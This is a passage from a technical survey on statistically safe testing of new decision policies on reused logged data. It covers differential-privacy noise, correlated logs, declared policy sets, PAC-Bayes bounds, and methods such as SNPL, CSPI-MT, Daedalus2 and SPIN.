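The cap is worthwhile for the first candidate. It lowers the expected score by only 0.016 because the candidate rarely produces the sequences with the largest weights. The test still requires 25 × 320,000, or 8 million, trajectories, which is a very large number. For the second candidate, capping removes nearly all of the value, so the candidate would fail the test against any reasonable baseline. Noise with caps therefore suits gradual changes to the current policy.

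The tester must set the cap in advance or using the search data, because a cap chosen to suit the test data would be another result that depends on the log. Pass-or-fail reports are more flexible because, as Dwork and colleagues point out for *SparseValidate*, their argument from counting possible reports needs no limit on the range of the scores or on the influence of one trajectory.

### Correlated and growing logs

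The theorems so far assume independent trajectories. Real logs may contain many days from the same patient, or many visitors who responded to the same news event. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, study how much adding noise can help when data points are correlated.

Some restriction is necessary because, if data points can be correlated in any way, even one fixed question can be impossible to answer. Suppose a source is equally likely to produce a data set in which every value is ½ or one in which every value is the same extreme, which is 0 in one version of the source and 1 in the other. A tester who sees only halves cannot tell whether the true average is ¼ or ¾. The analysis therefore covers only concentrated queries, whose average on a fresh data set is very likely to be close to the true average. Raw averages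 are then accurate by definition for a list of queries fixed in advance.

For adaptive queries, concentration is not enough to preserve the benefit of noise. With n independent trajectories, a tester who adds noise can answer on the order of n² queries to a fixed accuracy. Rapoport and colleagues prove that with correlated data, no method that adds independent noise from a fixed distribution to each average can answer more than about n, even if every query is as concentrated as Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee for independent data. Answering k queries then requires on the order of k trajectories instead of √k, the same rate of growth as with raw averages.

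The counterexample is a data set with a few distinct records, each repeated many times. The attacker asks about one group of possible records at a time. Each group makes up only a small share of the data, so every average stays within a narrow range and the query counts as concentrated. But all copies of a record add the same value to an average, which makes the record much easier to identify than a single data point. After enough noisy answers, the attacker can reconstruct the data set and ask a question that the tester gets badly wrong.

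Rapoport and colleagues also show that adding noise reaches the limit of about n queries, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof compares the real tester with an imaginary one that adds the same noise to the true averages. As long as every average in the log is close to the true one, the noise makes the two testers hard to tell apart. A proposer facing the imaginary tester learns nothing about the log, so it is unlikely to find a query on which the log is misleading. The same must then be true of a proposer facing the real tester.

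A log with 100 days from each of 100 patients resembles the counterexample, because noise that hides one day's data would not hide all of a patient's data. The tester can restore independence by treating all of a patient's days as one trajectory, as Theocharous and colleagues did with website users, but this reduces n from 10,000 to 100. The impossibility result applies only to fixed, independent noise, so other methods or stronger assumptions about the correlations might do better.

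*Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* extends the guarantees of differential privacy to logs that grow between tests. The proposer may use earlier reports and the current size of the log to decide when to submit a candidate, and the tester can give more accurate answers as data accumulate. When queries arrive in batches, the amount of data required still grows with the square root of the number of queries. For policy tests, a growing log may contain trajectories from several behavior policies. The tester must then compute each trajectory's importance weight using the policy that produced it, and add enough noise for the largest weight that any of those policies allows.

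### The limit near n² queries

For independent data, n² queries is close to the most that any practical method can answer in the worst case. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved the first limit of this kind, and Steinke and Ullman (2015) strengthened it to about n². Both proofs use fingerprinting codes, which were designed to trace pirated copies of digital content back to the customers who leaked them. Here, the proposer uses them to trace the tester's answers back to the trajectories in the log.

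The proposer assigns a random value of +1 or −1 to every possible trajectory and asks for the average over the n trajectories in the log. It multiplies the answer by each trajectory's value and adds the product to that trajectory's running score. A logged trajectory pulls each answer toward its own value by about 1/n, so its score rises by about k/n after k queries. The score of an absent trajectory only fluctuates. With raw averages, the fluctuations are about √(k/n), and the logged trajectories stand out after roughly n queries. If the tester adds as much noise as it can without making the answers useless, the fluctuations grow to about √k, and the proposer needs roughly n² queries. Once it has identified the log, it can exploit this knowledge with one more query.

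The attack must defeat two possible defenses. The tester could give the same answer every time, so the proposer varies the share of positive values from query to query. The tester could also ignore the log and compute the true average from the query itself. To prevent this, the proposer encrypts each value so that only someone who holds the matching trajectory can read it. The tester can then read only the values for trajectories in its log.

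Because the result relies on encryption, it needs the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Bassily and colleagues report that, under a strong form of this assumption, a tester with realistic computing time cannot even guarantee errors below 1/3 for many more than n² queries. Dwork and colleagues point out that the result also assumes a proposer who knows the true data distribution. That proposer could calculate every policy's value without the log.

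The limit hardly matters for policy tests, because with 10,000 trajectories, n² is 100 million tests. It matters more that no efficient method can improve on the √k growth for every distribution and every proposer. A tester who wants to do better needs to know something about the distribution or the proposer, or accept a very long computation.

Longer computations can, in principle, reduce the amount of logged data needed. In a method called private multiplicative weights, the tester answers from an artificial distribution over all possible trajectories. The tester uses the logged data, with noise added, only to check each answer, and adjusts the distribution when an answer is too far off. The distribution needs few adjustments to become accurate enough, so the data requirement grows with log k instead of √k, where k is the number of tests. But the tester has to store and update a weight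 for every possible trajectory, and there are about 10³⁰ of them if a trajectory consists of 100 yes-or-no entries.

### Using a known source of trajectories

*Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) avoids this computation for testers who already know roughly what distribution the data come from. The tester needs a program that generates trajectories from a known reference distribution. The true distribution may differ from the reference, but no trajectory can be more than 1/λ times as likely under the true distribution as under the reference. Huh calls such a true distribution λ-dense.

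The advertising log is an example if the website can generate realistic visitor profiles. The website's rule for assigning advertisements is known, so only the clicks are unknown. To build a reference distribution, the tester can generate a profile, assign an advertisement by that rule, and flip a fair coin to decide whether the visitor clicks. The coin gives each outcome probability ½, and the true probability is at most 1, so the true distribution is ½-dense relative to the reference.

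Huh's tester answers each query from a running approximation of the data and compares the answer with the log. If the error is too large, it corrects the approximation by adding a multiple of the query. The tester therefore stores only the queries that led to corrections, rather than a weight for every possible trajectory. It estimates new answers by sampling from the reference distribution. It makes at most on the order of 1/(λτ²) corrections, however many queries the proposer submits.

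The proof does not use differential privacy or added noise. Instead, it counts the possible exchanges, as the proof for the Ladder does, because a short list of the corrections is enough to reconstruct everything the proposer has seen. The data requirement is on the order of

log(k/τ)/(λτ⁴) + log(1/δ)/τ²,

which grows only with the logarithm of k, and the computing time is also manageable.

This method scales much worse with τ than adding noise does. At τ = 0.05, its 1/τ⁴ factor is 160,000, while the 1/τ² factor for noise is 400, so the method can help only when the number of tests is very large. Long trajectories are also a problem. If each of ten steps has an unknown yes-or-no outcome and the reference picks each outcome with a fair coin flip, the tester can guarantee only λ = 1/1,024, and the first term is 512 times larger than with a single outcome. A more accurate simulator would increase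 λ, but the tester would have to know in advance how far the simulator can be from the truth.

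## The case for fixing the set of candidate policies in advance

A tester can restrict which policies the proposer may submit and still report every result in full. Before anyone opens the log, the tester declares a set of policies, Π, and tests only members of that set. If a confidence bound holds for every policy in Π at once, it stays valid regardless of the order of the tests or the reasons for running them. The proposer may even read the raw log before choosing which members of Π to submit.

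### One bound for the whole set

Suppose that no policy in Π has an estimate more than τ above its true value. Then no bad policy in the set can pass, so a proposer who studies every trajectory in search of an overestimated policy will not find one that passes wrongly. This is a property of the log alone, and nothing the proposer does later can change it. The data requirement is the same as for a fixed list of tests, with the number of policies in the set, |Π|, in place of the number of tests. To keep the whole-sequence risk at δ, the tester needs

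n = ln(|Π|/δ)/(2τ²)

trajectories. In the running example, this is 1,981 trajectories for 1,000 policies and 3,363 for 1,000,000. A set that is a thousand times larger needs only 1.7 times as much data. With the 14,463 trajectories that 100 unrestricted pass-or-fail tests require, the tester could cover a declared set of about 10³⁰ policies, publish the log, and run any number of tests.

The remaining 5% of logs are more dangerous here than under the other approaches. If the estimates for some policies in Π are too high by more than τ, a proposer who can read the log can find those policies and submit them one after another. The risk of at least one false pass is still 5%, but one of these logs may lead to many false passes.

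In the advertising example, Π could consist of the 101 random policies and their reversals. The majority vote is not in this set, so the tester would refuse to test it. The proposer may still combine the policies by picking one at random for each visitor. The estimate for this mixture is the average of its members' estimates, and its true value is the average of their true values, so its error cannot exceed the largest error in the set. The mixture of the 101 adjusted policies has an estimate of 0.518, while the estimate for their majority vote is 0.64. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) uses this property to extend a bound for a finite number of deterministic policies to infinitely many randomized ones.

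### Infinite sets

Many useful sets of policies are infinite, so the formula with |Π| doesn't work for them. For these sets, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) uses methods that go back to the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis. These methods replace the number of policies with a measure of how many different patterns of choices the set can produce on a log.

Suppose a policy shows advertisement B to every visitor whose predicted interest is at least c, and A to everyone else. The cutoff c can take infinitely many values, but moving it changes the policy's choices in the log only when it crosses a logged visitor's predicted interest. On n logged visitors, cutoff policies therefore produce at most n + 1 patterns of choices. More generally, a set of policies with Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d produces at most about nᵈ patterns, so a term of roughly d × ln(n) replaces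 ln|Π|. The VC dimension is the largest number of visitors for whom the set can produce every possible pattern. It is 1 for cutoff policies, because no cutoff gives B to the less interested of two visitors and A to the other.

The union bound does not apply directly to the patterns, because they depend on the log. The proof instead compares the log with an imaginary second log of the same size, which makes the constants much worse. For scores of 0 or 1, a classic version of the inequality bounds the risk for cutoff rules by 4(2n + 1) × exp(−nτ²/8). A fine grid of cutoffs chosen in advance is usually the better choice. In the running example, the tester would need about 51,000 trajectories to cover every cutoff, but only 1,981 to cover a grid of 1,000.

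Some sets are too rich for any bound to help. If Π contained every rule for assigning advertisements to profiles, it would include the one that matches every click in the advertising log. The estimate for that rule is 0.5 too high, so the margin would have to be at least 0.5.

### Every policy in a Markov decision process

With several decisions in a row, even the set of all policies can be manageable if the log describes the environment fully enough. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, study Markov decision processes, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. There are S possible states, A actions and H steps per trajectory, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The tester counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and averages the rewards.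 The tester can then use these figures, instead of importance weights, to estimate the value of any policy.

A deterministic policy picks one of A actions for each state at each step, so there are A^(HS) such policies. With 10 steps, 20 states and 2 actions, that is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The logarithm of this number is only HS × ln(A), however. Yin and colleagues first bound the error for one fixed policy and then apply the union bound to all of them. To estimate every deterministic policy's total reward to within ε, the tester needs on the order of

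H³S/(d_m ε²)

trajectories, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d_m is the probability, under the behavior policy, of the rarest combination of step, state and action that it ever produces. The behavior policy must sometimes reach every state that any policy could reach.

The table converts these results to the running example's scale, where returns lie between 0 and 1 and the permitted error is τ = ε/H.

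| Policies covered | Trajectories needed (order of magnitude) | Multiple of the first row for H = 10, S = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy | 1/(d_m τ²) | 1 |
| Policies close to the estimated best one | H/(d_m τ²) | 10 |
| All deterministic policies | HS/(d_m τ²) | 200 |

With 20 states and 2 actions, d_m can be at most 1/40, so the last row requires at least 3.2 million trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is a lot of data, but Yin and colleagues point out that the error of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They also prove that no method can cover all deterministic policies with fewer than about H/(d_m τ²) trajectories, so their method may need up to S times as many trajectories as necessary.

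The second row is unusual because its set of policies depends on the log. The set contains every policy whose estimated value is within √H/S of the highest-estimated policy's value, from every state and at every step. The proof still works because the highest-estimated policy's estimated future value after a given step depends only on data about later steps, which is independent of the data about that step.

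Such a bound also makes it possible to search for the best policy without splitting the log. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the policy with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best policy in the set. In a simulation with two states and 2,048 logged trajectories, Yin and colleagues found that this gap grew with the number of steps at the rate their theory predicts. They did not measure the largest error over all policies, because there are too many to check.

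The assumption about states is hard to meet. A log of insulin doses does not record everything in the body that affects the next glucose reading, so the calculation could be wrong no matter how many trajectories it uses.

### Testing several cutoffs together

A simpler set of policies, with one decision per person, allows much sharper tests. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT* (calibrated safe policy improvement with multiple testing), consider policies that treat everyone whose score is at or above a cutoff. The score might be a predicted benefit or a measure of risk, and the cutoffs come from a preset list.

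The program uses 20% of the data to choose which cutoffs to test:

1. It estimates how likely each cutoff is to pass on the other 80%, and selects the likeliest.
2. It considers only cutoffs with at least as large an estimated improvement, starting with those whose estimates correlate most strongly with the first.
3. It adds a cutoff if all selected cutoffs would still be predicted to pass a joint test.

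The program then runs the joint test on the 80%. Neighboring cutoffs select mostly the same people for treatment, so the union bound would overcorrect. The program instead estimates the correlations between the errors in their estimates, simulates 10,000 sets of normally distributed errors with those correlations, and widens the lower bounds just enough that they all hold at once at the chosen confidence level. If several cutoffs pass, it picks the one with the highest estimate on the entire data set. Reusing the test data for this choice is harmless because the bounds cover all the cutoffs that passed.

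Cho and colleagues compared CSPI-MT with two versions of the 2015 procedure by Thomas and colleagues, which tests a single candidate. In one comparison, they drew samples of 25,000 from the 33,797 participants in a French job counseling experiment and used age as the score. The version based on Hoeffding's inequality never found an improvement, although at least half the cutoffs were better than the baseline. At a permitted error rate of 5%, CSPI-MT found an improvement about 50% more often than the version based on the t-test, and more than twice as often on two artificial data sets.

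Most of this advantage may come from using a regression model to reduce the noise in the estimates, which the older procedure does not do, rather than from testing several cutoffs. CSPI, a version that also uses a regression model but tests only one cutoff, more than doubled the detection rate on the artificial data too. Testing several cutoffs helped most when the score was only loosely related to who benefits, because a single cutoff chosen using 20% of the data is then unreliable.

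To measure errors, Cho and colleagues simulated a treatment that slightly harms everyone on average, with treating nobody as the baseline. Adopting the cutoff with the largest estimated gain was wrong more than 80% of the time. All the methods with a safety test kept their error rates below the permitted level, for levels from 1% to 20%. The article gives the sample size as 12,000 in the text but 2,000 in a caption. The guarantee is asymptotic, which means it holds only in the limit as the sample grows, so these simulations are the main evidence that it works at moderate sample sizes.

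### SNPL: a noisy selection from the declared set

A declared set can contain thousands of policies when only a few are worth testing. Covering the whole set makes every bound wider, and splitting the data between selection and testing leaves less for the test. *SNPL* (safe noisy policy learning; Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) instead uses all the data both to select a few policies and to test them. It can require a policy to improve a goal, such as user retention, without making other outcomes, such as cost, worse than an agreed limit.

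The first step reduces the declared set to at most η policies. For each policy, the program computes a lower confidence bound on the margin by which the policy meets each requirement, and takes the smallest of these bounds. It adds Laplace noise to this figure and keeps the policy if the result exceeds a noisy threshold around zero. The program stops once it has kept η policies or checked them all. With enough noise, the selection is differentially private.

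The second step computes joint lower bounds for the surviving policies on the same data. Because the selection used those data, the program runs the joint test at a stricter level than the permitted error rate δ:

δ′ = (δ − s) × exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/s)/2)),

where s is a small part of δ that the program sets aside, choosing its size to make δ′ as large as possible. Cho and colleagues set ε = 0.1/√n, which makes δ′ independent of n. A permitted error rate of 10% then becomes about 8.1%, a small price for using the data twice.

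In the last step, the program finds the policies whose lower bounds are all above zero and returns the one with the highest estimated goal outcome. If no policy qualifies, it returns the baseline policy.

SNPL has two versions with different guarantees. The finite-sample version uses importance-weighted scores, an inequality based on their measured variance, and a union bound over the surviving policies. It keeps the error rate within δ at every sample size if the observations are independent, the outcomes are bounded and the treatment probabilities are known. The asymptotic version uses regression-adjusted estimates and the same kind of joint normal test as CSPI-MT. It produces narrower bounds but guarantees the error rate only as n approaches infinity.

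#### The text-message experiment

Cho and colleagues tested both versions on data from a large consumer technology company, which had randomly assigned users to one of two treatments with equal probability. The aim was to choose who would receive text messages so that retention would rise and messaging costs would increase by no more than 50%. They used most of the 1.2 million observations to build a set of 2,949 policies, and kept about 13,000 observations for selection and testing. For each sample size, they drew 300 samples with replacement from those 13,000 observations and applied every method at a permitted error rate of 10%. They compared the two versions with a union-bound correction for all 2,949 policies and with data splitting that used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data for selection.

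With 12,000 observations, the finite-sample version of SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of samples, while the best alternative found one in 34%. SNPL's average gain in retention was 150% higher than the best alternative's. The asymptotic methods needed far fewer observations. With 1,000, SNPL found an acceptable policy more often than the best alternative, by about 30 percentage points, but with 4,000, the correction for all 2,949 policies produced larger average gains than SNPL did.

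Neither version of SNPL recommended an unacceptable policy at any sample size, nor did the correction for all policies or the finite-sample versions of data splitting. With at most 500 observations, up to 44% of the policies recommended by the asymptotic versions of data splitting were unacceptable. This is a share of recommendations, while the 10% limit applies to all samples, including those that led to no change, so the figure does not by itself show how far the limit was exceeded. It does show why asymptotic guarantees should be treated with caution in small samples.

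The selection step seems to have contributed less to these results than the description suggests. In the published formula, the noise added to each policy has a scale of 4Bη/ε, where B is the most that one observation can change a lower bound. With η = 10, B at least 8/n, and n = 12,000 observations, the scale was about 29, although all outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Noise that large makes the selection nearly random. SNPL probably did better than the correction for all policies mainly because it corrected for 10 policies instead of 2,949, which narrows the bounds about as much as doubling the data would.

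A random selection works if a large share of the declared policies are good, which is plausible for policies built from over a million other observations. In an artificial example with 500 to 2,500 simple cutoff rules and clearer differences between policies, SNPL found an acceptable policy in only about 20% of samples, while correcting for all policies found one in 54% to 63%. Cho and colleagues say they designed SNPL for large sets of policies and weak signals, and plan to look for better settings elsewhere.

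#### One selection only

SNPL's guarantee covers one run that returns one policy. The final choice depends on lower bounds without added noise, so its result can reveal much more about the log than the noisy selection does. If the proposer sees that result, declares a new set and runs SNPL on the same log, the second run has no guarantee. A tester who expects a long sequence of proposals needs bounds for every policy in the declared set, as in the correction for all 2,949. Those bounds would remain valid for any later choice from the same set. SNPL gets narrower bounds by dropping this guarantee.

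### Are neural networks too large a set?

Many modern policies are neural networks, which have too many possible settings for a count to be useful. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can represent up to 2^(32,000,000) policies. Each bit adds about 139 trajectories in the running example, so the tester would need about 4.4 billion trajectories. Bounds based on complexity measures for infinite sets have a similar problem. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) notes that these bounds are conservative because they have to hold for the worst policy in the set.

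But the proposer can train one network on separate search data, freeze it, and declare a small family of policies based on its output instead of every possible network. A family of 1,000 cutoffs needs 1,981 trajectories, however large the network. Similarly, the 2,949 text-message policies came from models trained on data outside the test set.

An even smaller family consists of mixtures of the current policy and the new one. For each trajectory, a mixture follows the new policy with some probability and the current policy otherwise. A mixture's error cannot exceed the larger error of the two policies, so a bound for those two covers all of the infinitely many mixtures. With scores in [0,1], that takes 738 trajectories. Mixtures close to the current policy also have smaller importance weights if the current policy recorded the log. In the advertising example with weights of up to 4, a mixture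 that follows the new policy for 20% of visitors shows B with probability 0.32, compared with 0.8 under the new policy alone, so its largest weight is 1.6.

The tester can also favor policies near the current one, without excluding the rest, by giving them a larger share of the permitted risk. Suppose it divides half of the 5% among ten small variations on the current policy and the other half among a million other policies. For the usual margin, testing each variation requires 1,199 trajectories and testing each of the others requires 3,501, and all the tests can use the same log.

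PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to infinite sets. Before seeing the data, the tester chooses a probability distribution over policies, called the prior, which plays the role of the unequal shares. The proposer may then use the log to choose any other distribution, and it submits a policy that draws from that distribution at random. The margin depends on the relative entropy between the two distributions, which measures how far the new one departs from the prior. If the prior spreads its weight equally over a finite set and the proposer picks a single policy, the relative entropy is exactly ln|Π|. The bound holds for all distributions at once, so the proposer can adapt to the log as freely as with a finite set. *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (Gouverneur, 2025) notes that common training methods such as proximal policy optimization already penalize relative entropy to a prior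 policy. It also notes that many earlier PAC-Bayes bounds contain a parameter that the tester must set before seeing the data.

These bounds can be tight enough to use with neural networks, at least for single decisions. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin, 2022) optimizes such a bound directly to find a policy that is provably better than the one that generated the log, using all the data and no separate test set. In experiments, *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) used the same approach to produce randomized neural-network policies with competitive rewards and nontrivial guarantees.

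A small set may leave out the policy worth deploying. If a proposer reads the log and finds a promising policy outside the declared set, the tester cannot add it without losing the guarantee, and the proposer has to wait for new data. A tester who expects this to happen has reason to declare a larger set at the start.

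## The case that reuse does little harm

A tester can also keep testing on the same trajectories without correcting for the reuse. Researchers who recommend this accept losing the formal guarantee. They argue that a proposer who is trying to improve a policy carries very little information from one test to the next, and that throwing away test data does more harm than the error introduced by reusing it.

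### How Daedalus2 reuses its test data

Thomas and colleagues make this argument for Daedalus2, the variant of Daedalus they recommend. Daedalus2 never empties its test set, so it tests each candidate on all the test trajectories collected so far, including those that influenced the choice of that candidate. For instance, if the first candidate passes its test, it usually collects the second batch. The training part of that batch helps determine the second candidate, which Daedalus2 then tests on the test trajectories from both batches. Thomas and colleagues compare this to choosing a hypothesis based on an experiment and then testing it on the same data. Daedalus2 also uses the test trajectories to estimate which approved policy is best and should collect the next batch. They consider this additional dependence minor.

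They claim no proof for Daedalus2 beyond the first change of policy. Until then, the initial policy collects all the data, so each test that uses the capped bound keeps its usual guarantee. For later tests, they judge that the old test data can only weakly steer the search toward a policy that would wrongly pass a test on the same data, because it affects only which policy collects new data. They also expect the capped bound's conservatism to far outweigh the error from reuse.

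In return, the test set keeps growing. Suppose each batch in the running example adds 600 test trajectories and the first nine candidates all succeed. Daedalus tests the tenth candidate on 600 trajectories, with a margin of 0.05, while Daedalus2 tests it on 6,000, with a margin of 0.016.

The counting argument for pass-or-fail reports gives a limit on the harm. The first test has two possible outcomes, so the second candidate's risk of a false pass is at most 2 × 5%, or 10%. By the tenth candidate, the earlier tests have 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of outcomes, and the same calculation gives no useful limit. But a tester could correct for all 512 by widening the margin from 0.016 to 0.028, which is still much narrower than 0.05. Keeping the old test data can therefore be worthwhile even with a full correction for each test. This assumes the program uses the test data only to pass or fail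 candidates, so Daedalus2 would need a somewhat larger correction.

Some later work discards old test data anyway. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of safety test to a simulated self-driving car. The program collects 39 trajectories at a time and uses two-thirds of them for testing. When it adopts a new policy, it discards all its training and test data, so it tests the next candidate on only 26 trajectories.

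### Few errors in three simulated tasks

Thomas and colleagues ran Daedalus2 with δ = 5% per test on three tasks: a gridworld, in which the program has to cross a four-by-four grid from corner to corner; Mountain Car; and an advertising task built from a large company's data. They tried the capped bound, the t-test and the bootstrap, each with two ways of searching for candidates. The program never approved a policy worse than the baseline in the gridworld or the advertising task. In Mountain Car, every version had an error rate below 0.6%.

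The paper does not state whether these rates count tests or whole runs. They probably count individual tests, because the published averages for the gridworld and Mountain Car cover 100 runs each, and a single error in 100 runs would be a rate of 1%. The Mountain Car runs extend to 900 trajectories in batches of 50, or about 18 tests per run. At 0.6% per test, up to 11% of runs could contain an error. The advertising results average only ten runs, and finding no errors in ten runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to 26% of runs, at 95% confidence.

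These results show that the whole procedure rarely made errors on these tasks. They are much weaker evidence about reuse, because the experiments never compare it with using fresh test data. The capped bound is conservative, which could have hidden an effect of reuse, as Thomas and colleagues expected. That cannot explain the bootstrap's results, because the bootstrap is far less conservative and its error rate in Mountain Car was also below 0.6%.

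A likelier explanation for the bootstrap is that few candidates were worse than the baseline, which was the estimated value of the initial policy. The initial policies left room for improvement. If a candidate is truly better than the baseline, passing it is correct, however much the log overestimates its value, so reuse could have biased many estimates upward without causing any false passes. There were also only about 14 rounds in the gridworld and 18 in Mountain Car, so any bias had little time to build up.

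### SPIN: reuse when the environment changes

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, also reuse test data, but when the value of every policy changes over time. Their program, SPIN, uses importance weights to estimate the reward a candidate policy would have received in each past episode, fits a smooth trend to these estimates, and extends it into the near future. To measure uncertainty, it repeatedly flips the signs of the deviations from the trend at random and refits the trend. A candidate passes if the lower bound on its future value is above the upper bound for a known safe policy.

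Chandak and colleagues write that each test should ideally use data that no earlier test has used. They reuse data anyway because tests on new data alone would have much wider confidence intervals. They call the resulting dependence between tests a subtle source of error and argue from their experiments that it can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming the environment never changes.

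The table gives the percentage of cases in which the program chose a policy worse than the safe one, in a simulated recommendation system where users' interests vary with the seasons. The target was at most 5%.

| Version | No change | Slow change | Medium change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, 25% of data for testing | 0.0 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| SPIN, 75% for testing | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
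| SPIN, 50% for testing | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| SPIN, 50% for testing, search by average instead of lower bound | 0.2 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Safety test that ignores change | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| No safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

These figures support Chandak and colleagues' comparison. SPIN's total violation rate was at most 7.1%, so reuse cannot have added more than that, while ignoring change led to rates of 12% to 20%. The experiment does not show whether reuse is harmless relative to the 5% target.

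The last row of the table shows how often a program with no safety test chose a worse policy. Without any change in the environment, it did so only 9.4% of the time. A test that wrongly passes 5% of bad candidates would reduce this to about 0.5%, so SPIN's rates of 0 to 0.2% are unremarkable with or without reuse. With change, the program chose a worse policy about 39% of the time. The same calculation gives about 2%, but SPIN's rates were 3.6% to 7.1%. This suggests that SPIN passed bad candidates more often than intended, though the calculation is rough because the program with no test uses all its data to search for candidates and so finds different ones. Reuse may have contributed, but so may a poor fit of the trend or the bootstrap, which is only approximate in small samples.

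The theorem for SPIN shows that the confidence interval for a policy's future value reaches the stated coverage as the number of episodes goes to infinity, if the trajectories are independent and the trend has the assumed form. It does not apply to candidates chosen based on earlier results from the same test data, so it also leaves open whether reuse does harm.

### Similar candidates share their errors

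*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers one general reason why reuse might do little harm, which experiments on a few tasks cannot provide. New models tend to resemble old ones. If the test data give an accurate estimate for one model, they can hardly give a very wrong estimate for another that gets nearly the same examples right and wrong. The paper was prompted by retests of popular image classifiers that found little or no overfitting.

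They define the similarity of two classifiers as the probability that both are right or both are wrong on a random example. Suppose there are k classifiers, fixed in advance, and a reference set of N classifiers. Each of the k must have a similarity of at least η to a reference whose true error rate is no higher than its own, and to another whose rate is no lower. The probability that any of the k estimates is wrong by τ or more is then at most

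2N × exp(−nτ²/2) + 2k × exp(−(nτ/4) × ln(1 + τ/(4(1 − η)))).

The first term covers the references, whose estimates must be accurate to within half the margin. That takes four times as much data as the full margin would. The second term covers the differences between each classifier and its reference. When η is close to 1, these differences are zero on nearly all examples, so they have little noise and the term shrinks quickly as n grows. The bound therefore helps when k is very large and N is modest.

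The tree of possible candidates for 100 pass-or-fail tests is such a case, with k = 2¹⁰⁰ − 1. If 1,000 references covered the whole tree at a similarity of 99%, and every score were 0 or 1, the tester would need about 7,900 trajectories instead of 14,463. The references would have to cover every candidate the proposer might submit on any draw of the log, so it is not enough to find that the 100 submitted candidates resemble one another.

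Mania and colleagues also give a bound for testers who report exact averages. Under certain conditions, the error grows as k^(1/4)/√n instead of √(k/n), the same improvement that adding noise achieves. However, the required similarity rises steeply with the number of tests. For τ = 0.05, it is about 98% for 100 tests and 99.99% for 10,000. The bound's constants are also large, so in the running example 100 tests would need about 200,000 trajectories, more than the 152,000 needed with separate data for each test.

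To see how similar real models are, Mania and colleagues compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The average similarity between two models was 0.85. It would have been 0.62 if models with the same accuracies had made their errors independently. They then calculated how many models, fixed in advance, a tester could evaluate on 50,000 images with a 95% probability that every estimate is within one percentage point of the truth:

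| Assumption | Models fixed in advance | Pass-or-fail tests whose full tree fits |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound, similarity ignored | 257,397 | 17 |
| Every pair has a similarity of at least 0.85 | about 1 million | 19 |
| All models are right on a shared set of easy images and err independently on the rest | about 100 million | 26 |

The last column shows how many adaptive tests their results allow, which is the largest k for which 2ᵏ − 1 is within the limit. Similarity alone adds only two tests, because each further test doubles the size of the tree. The assumption in the last row adds nine. That assumption does not hold exactly for these models, because they also tend to fail on the same hard images, but Mania and colleagues think this probably makes the true limit even higher.

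Automated searches also produce similar models. Mania and colleagues ran a search that adaptively chose designs for image classifiers. A random sample of 20 designs had an average similarity of 97.5%, compared with the roughly 94% expected if their errors were independent. They leave open whether other kinds of classification show the same pattern.

The argument is plausible for policies that make small changes to the current one, although the theorem does not directly apply to importance-weighted returns, which are not simply right or wrong. The argument does not cover the majority vote in the advertising example, because that vote combines policies that agree on only about half of all profiles.

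### Proposers who forget or stop responding

A second explanation concerns how proposers use results. In the worst case, a proposer remembers every result exactly and combines them all in its last candidate. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, study two milder kinds of proposer. Both keep everything they remember in a list of numbers called a state. After each test, the proposer updates its state with the new result, and the state alone determines the next candidate.

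A progressive proposer gradually forgets. If two copies of it start in different states and then see the same result, the distance between their states shrinks by a factor of at least λ, where λ is less than 1. The influence of an old result therefore fades by that factor with every test. Zrnic and Hardt also assume that the state is rounded to a grid with spacing Δ. Once the influence of old results falls below Δ, it disappears completely, and only the last m results matter:

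m = ln(L/((1 − λ)λΔ)) / ln(1/λ).

L limits how strongly the state responds to one new result, and each result is a number between 0 and 1. The table gives m for L = 1.

| λ | Results that matter if Δ = 0.01 | Results that matter if Δ = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 56 |
| 0.9 | 67 | 373 |
| 0.99 | 918 | 4,125 |

With k tests, the error is at most on the order of √(m log k / n), ignoring further logarithmic factors. The tester only has to round the averages, not add noise. If reports are pass-or-fail and only the last nine results matter, each test has at most 2⁹ possible candidates. In the running example, 100 tests then require 2,768 trajectories instead of 14,463.

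The benefit depends heavily on the rounding. Zrnic and Hardt justify rounding by noting that computers store numbers with finite precision and that people usually consider only the first few decimals. But ordinary computer arithmetic has a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁶. With λ = 0.9, that spacing lets the proposer remember 373 results, so the bound gives no advantage for a series of 100 tests. Zrnic and Hardt prove that without any rounding, a progressive proposer can overfit as much as one with perfect memory, because it can store old results in ever smaller digits.

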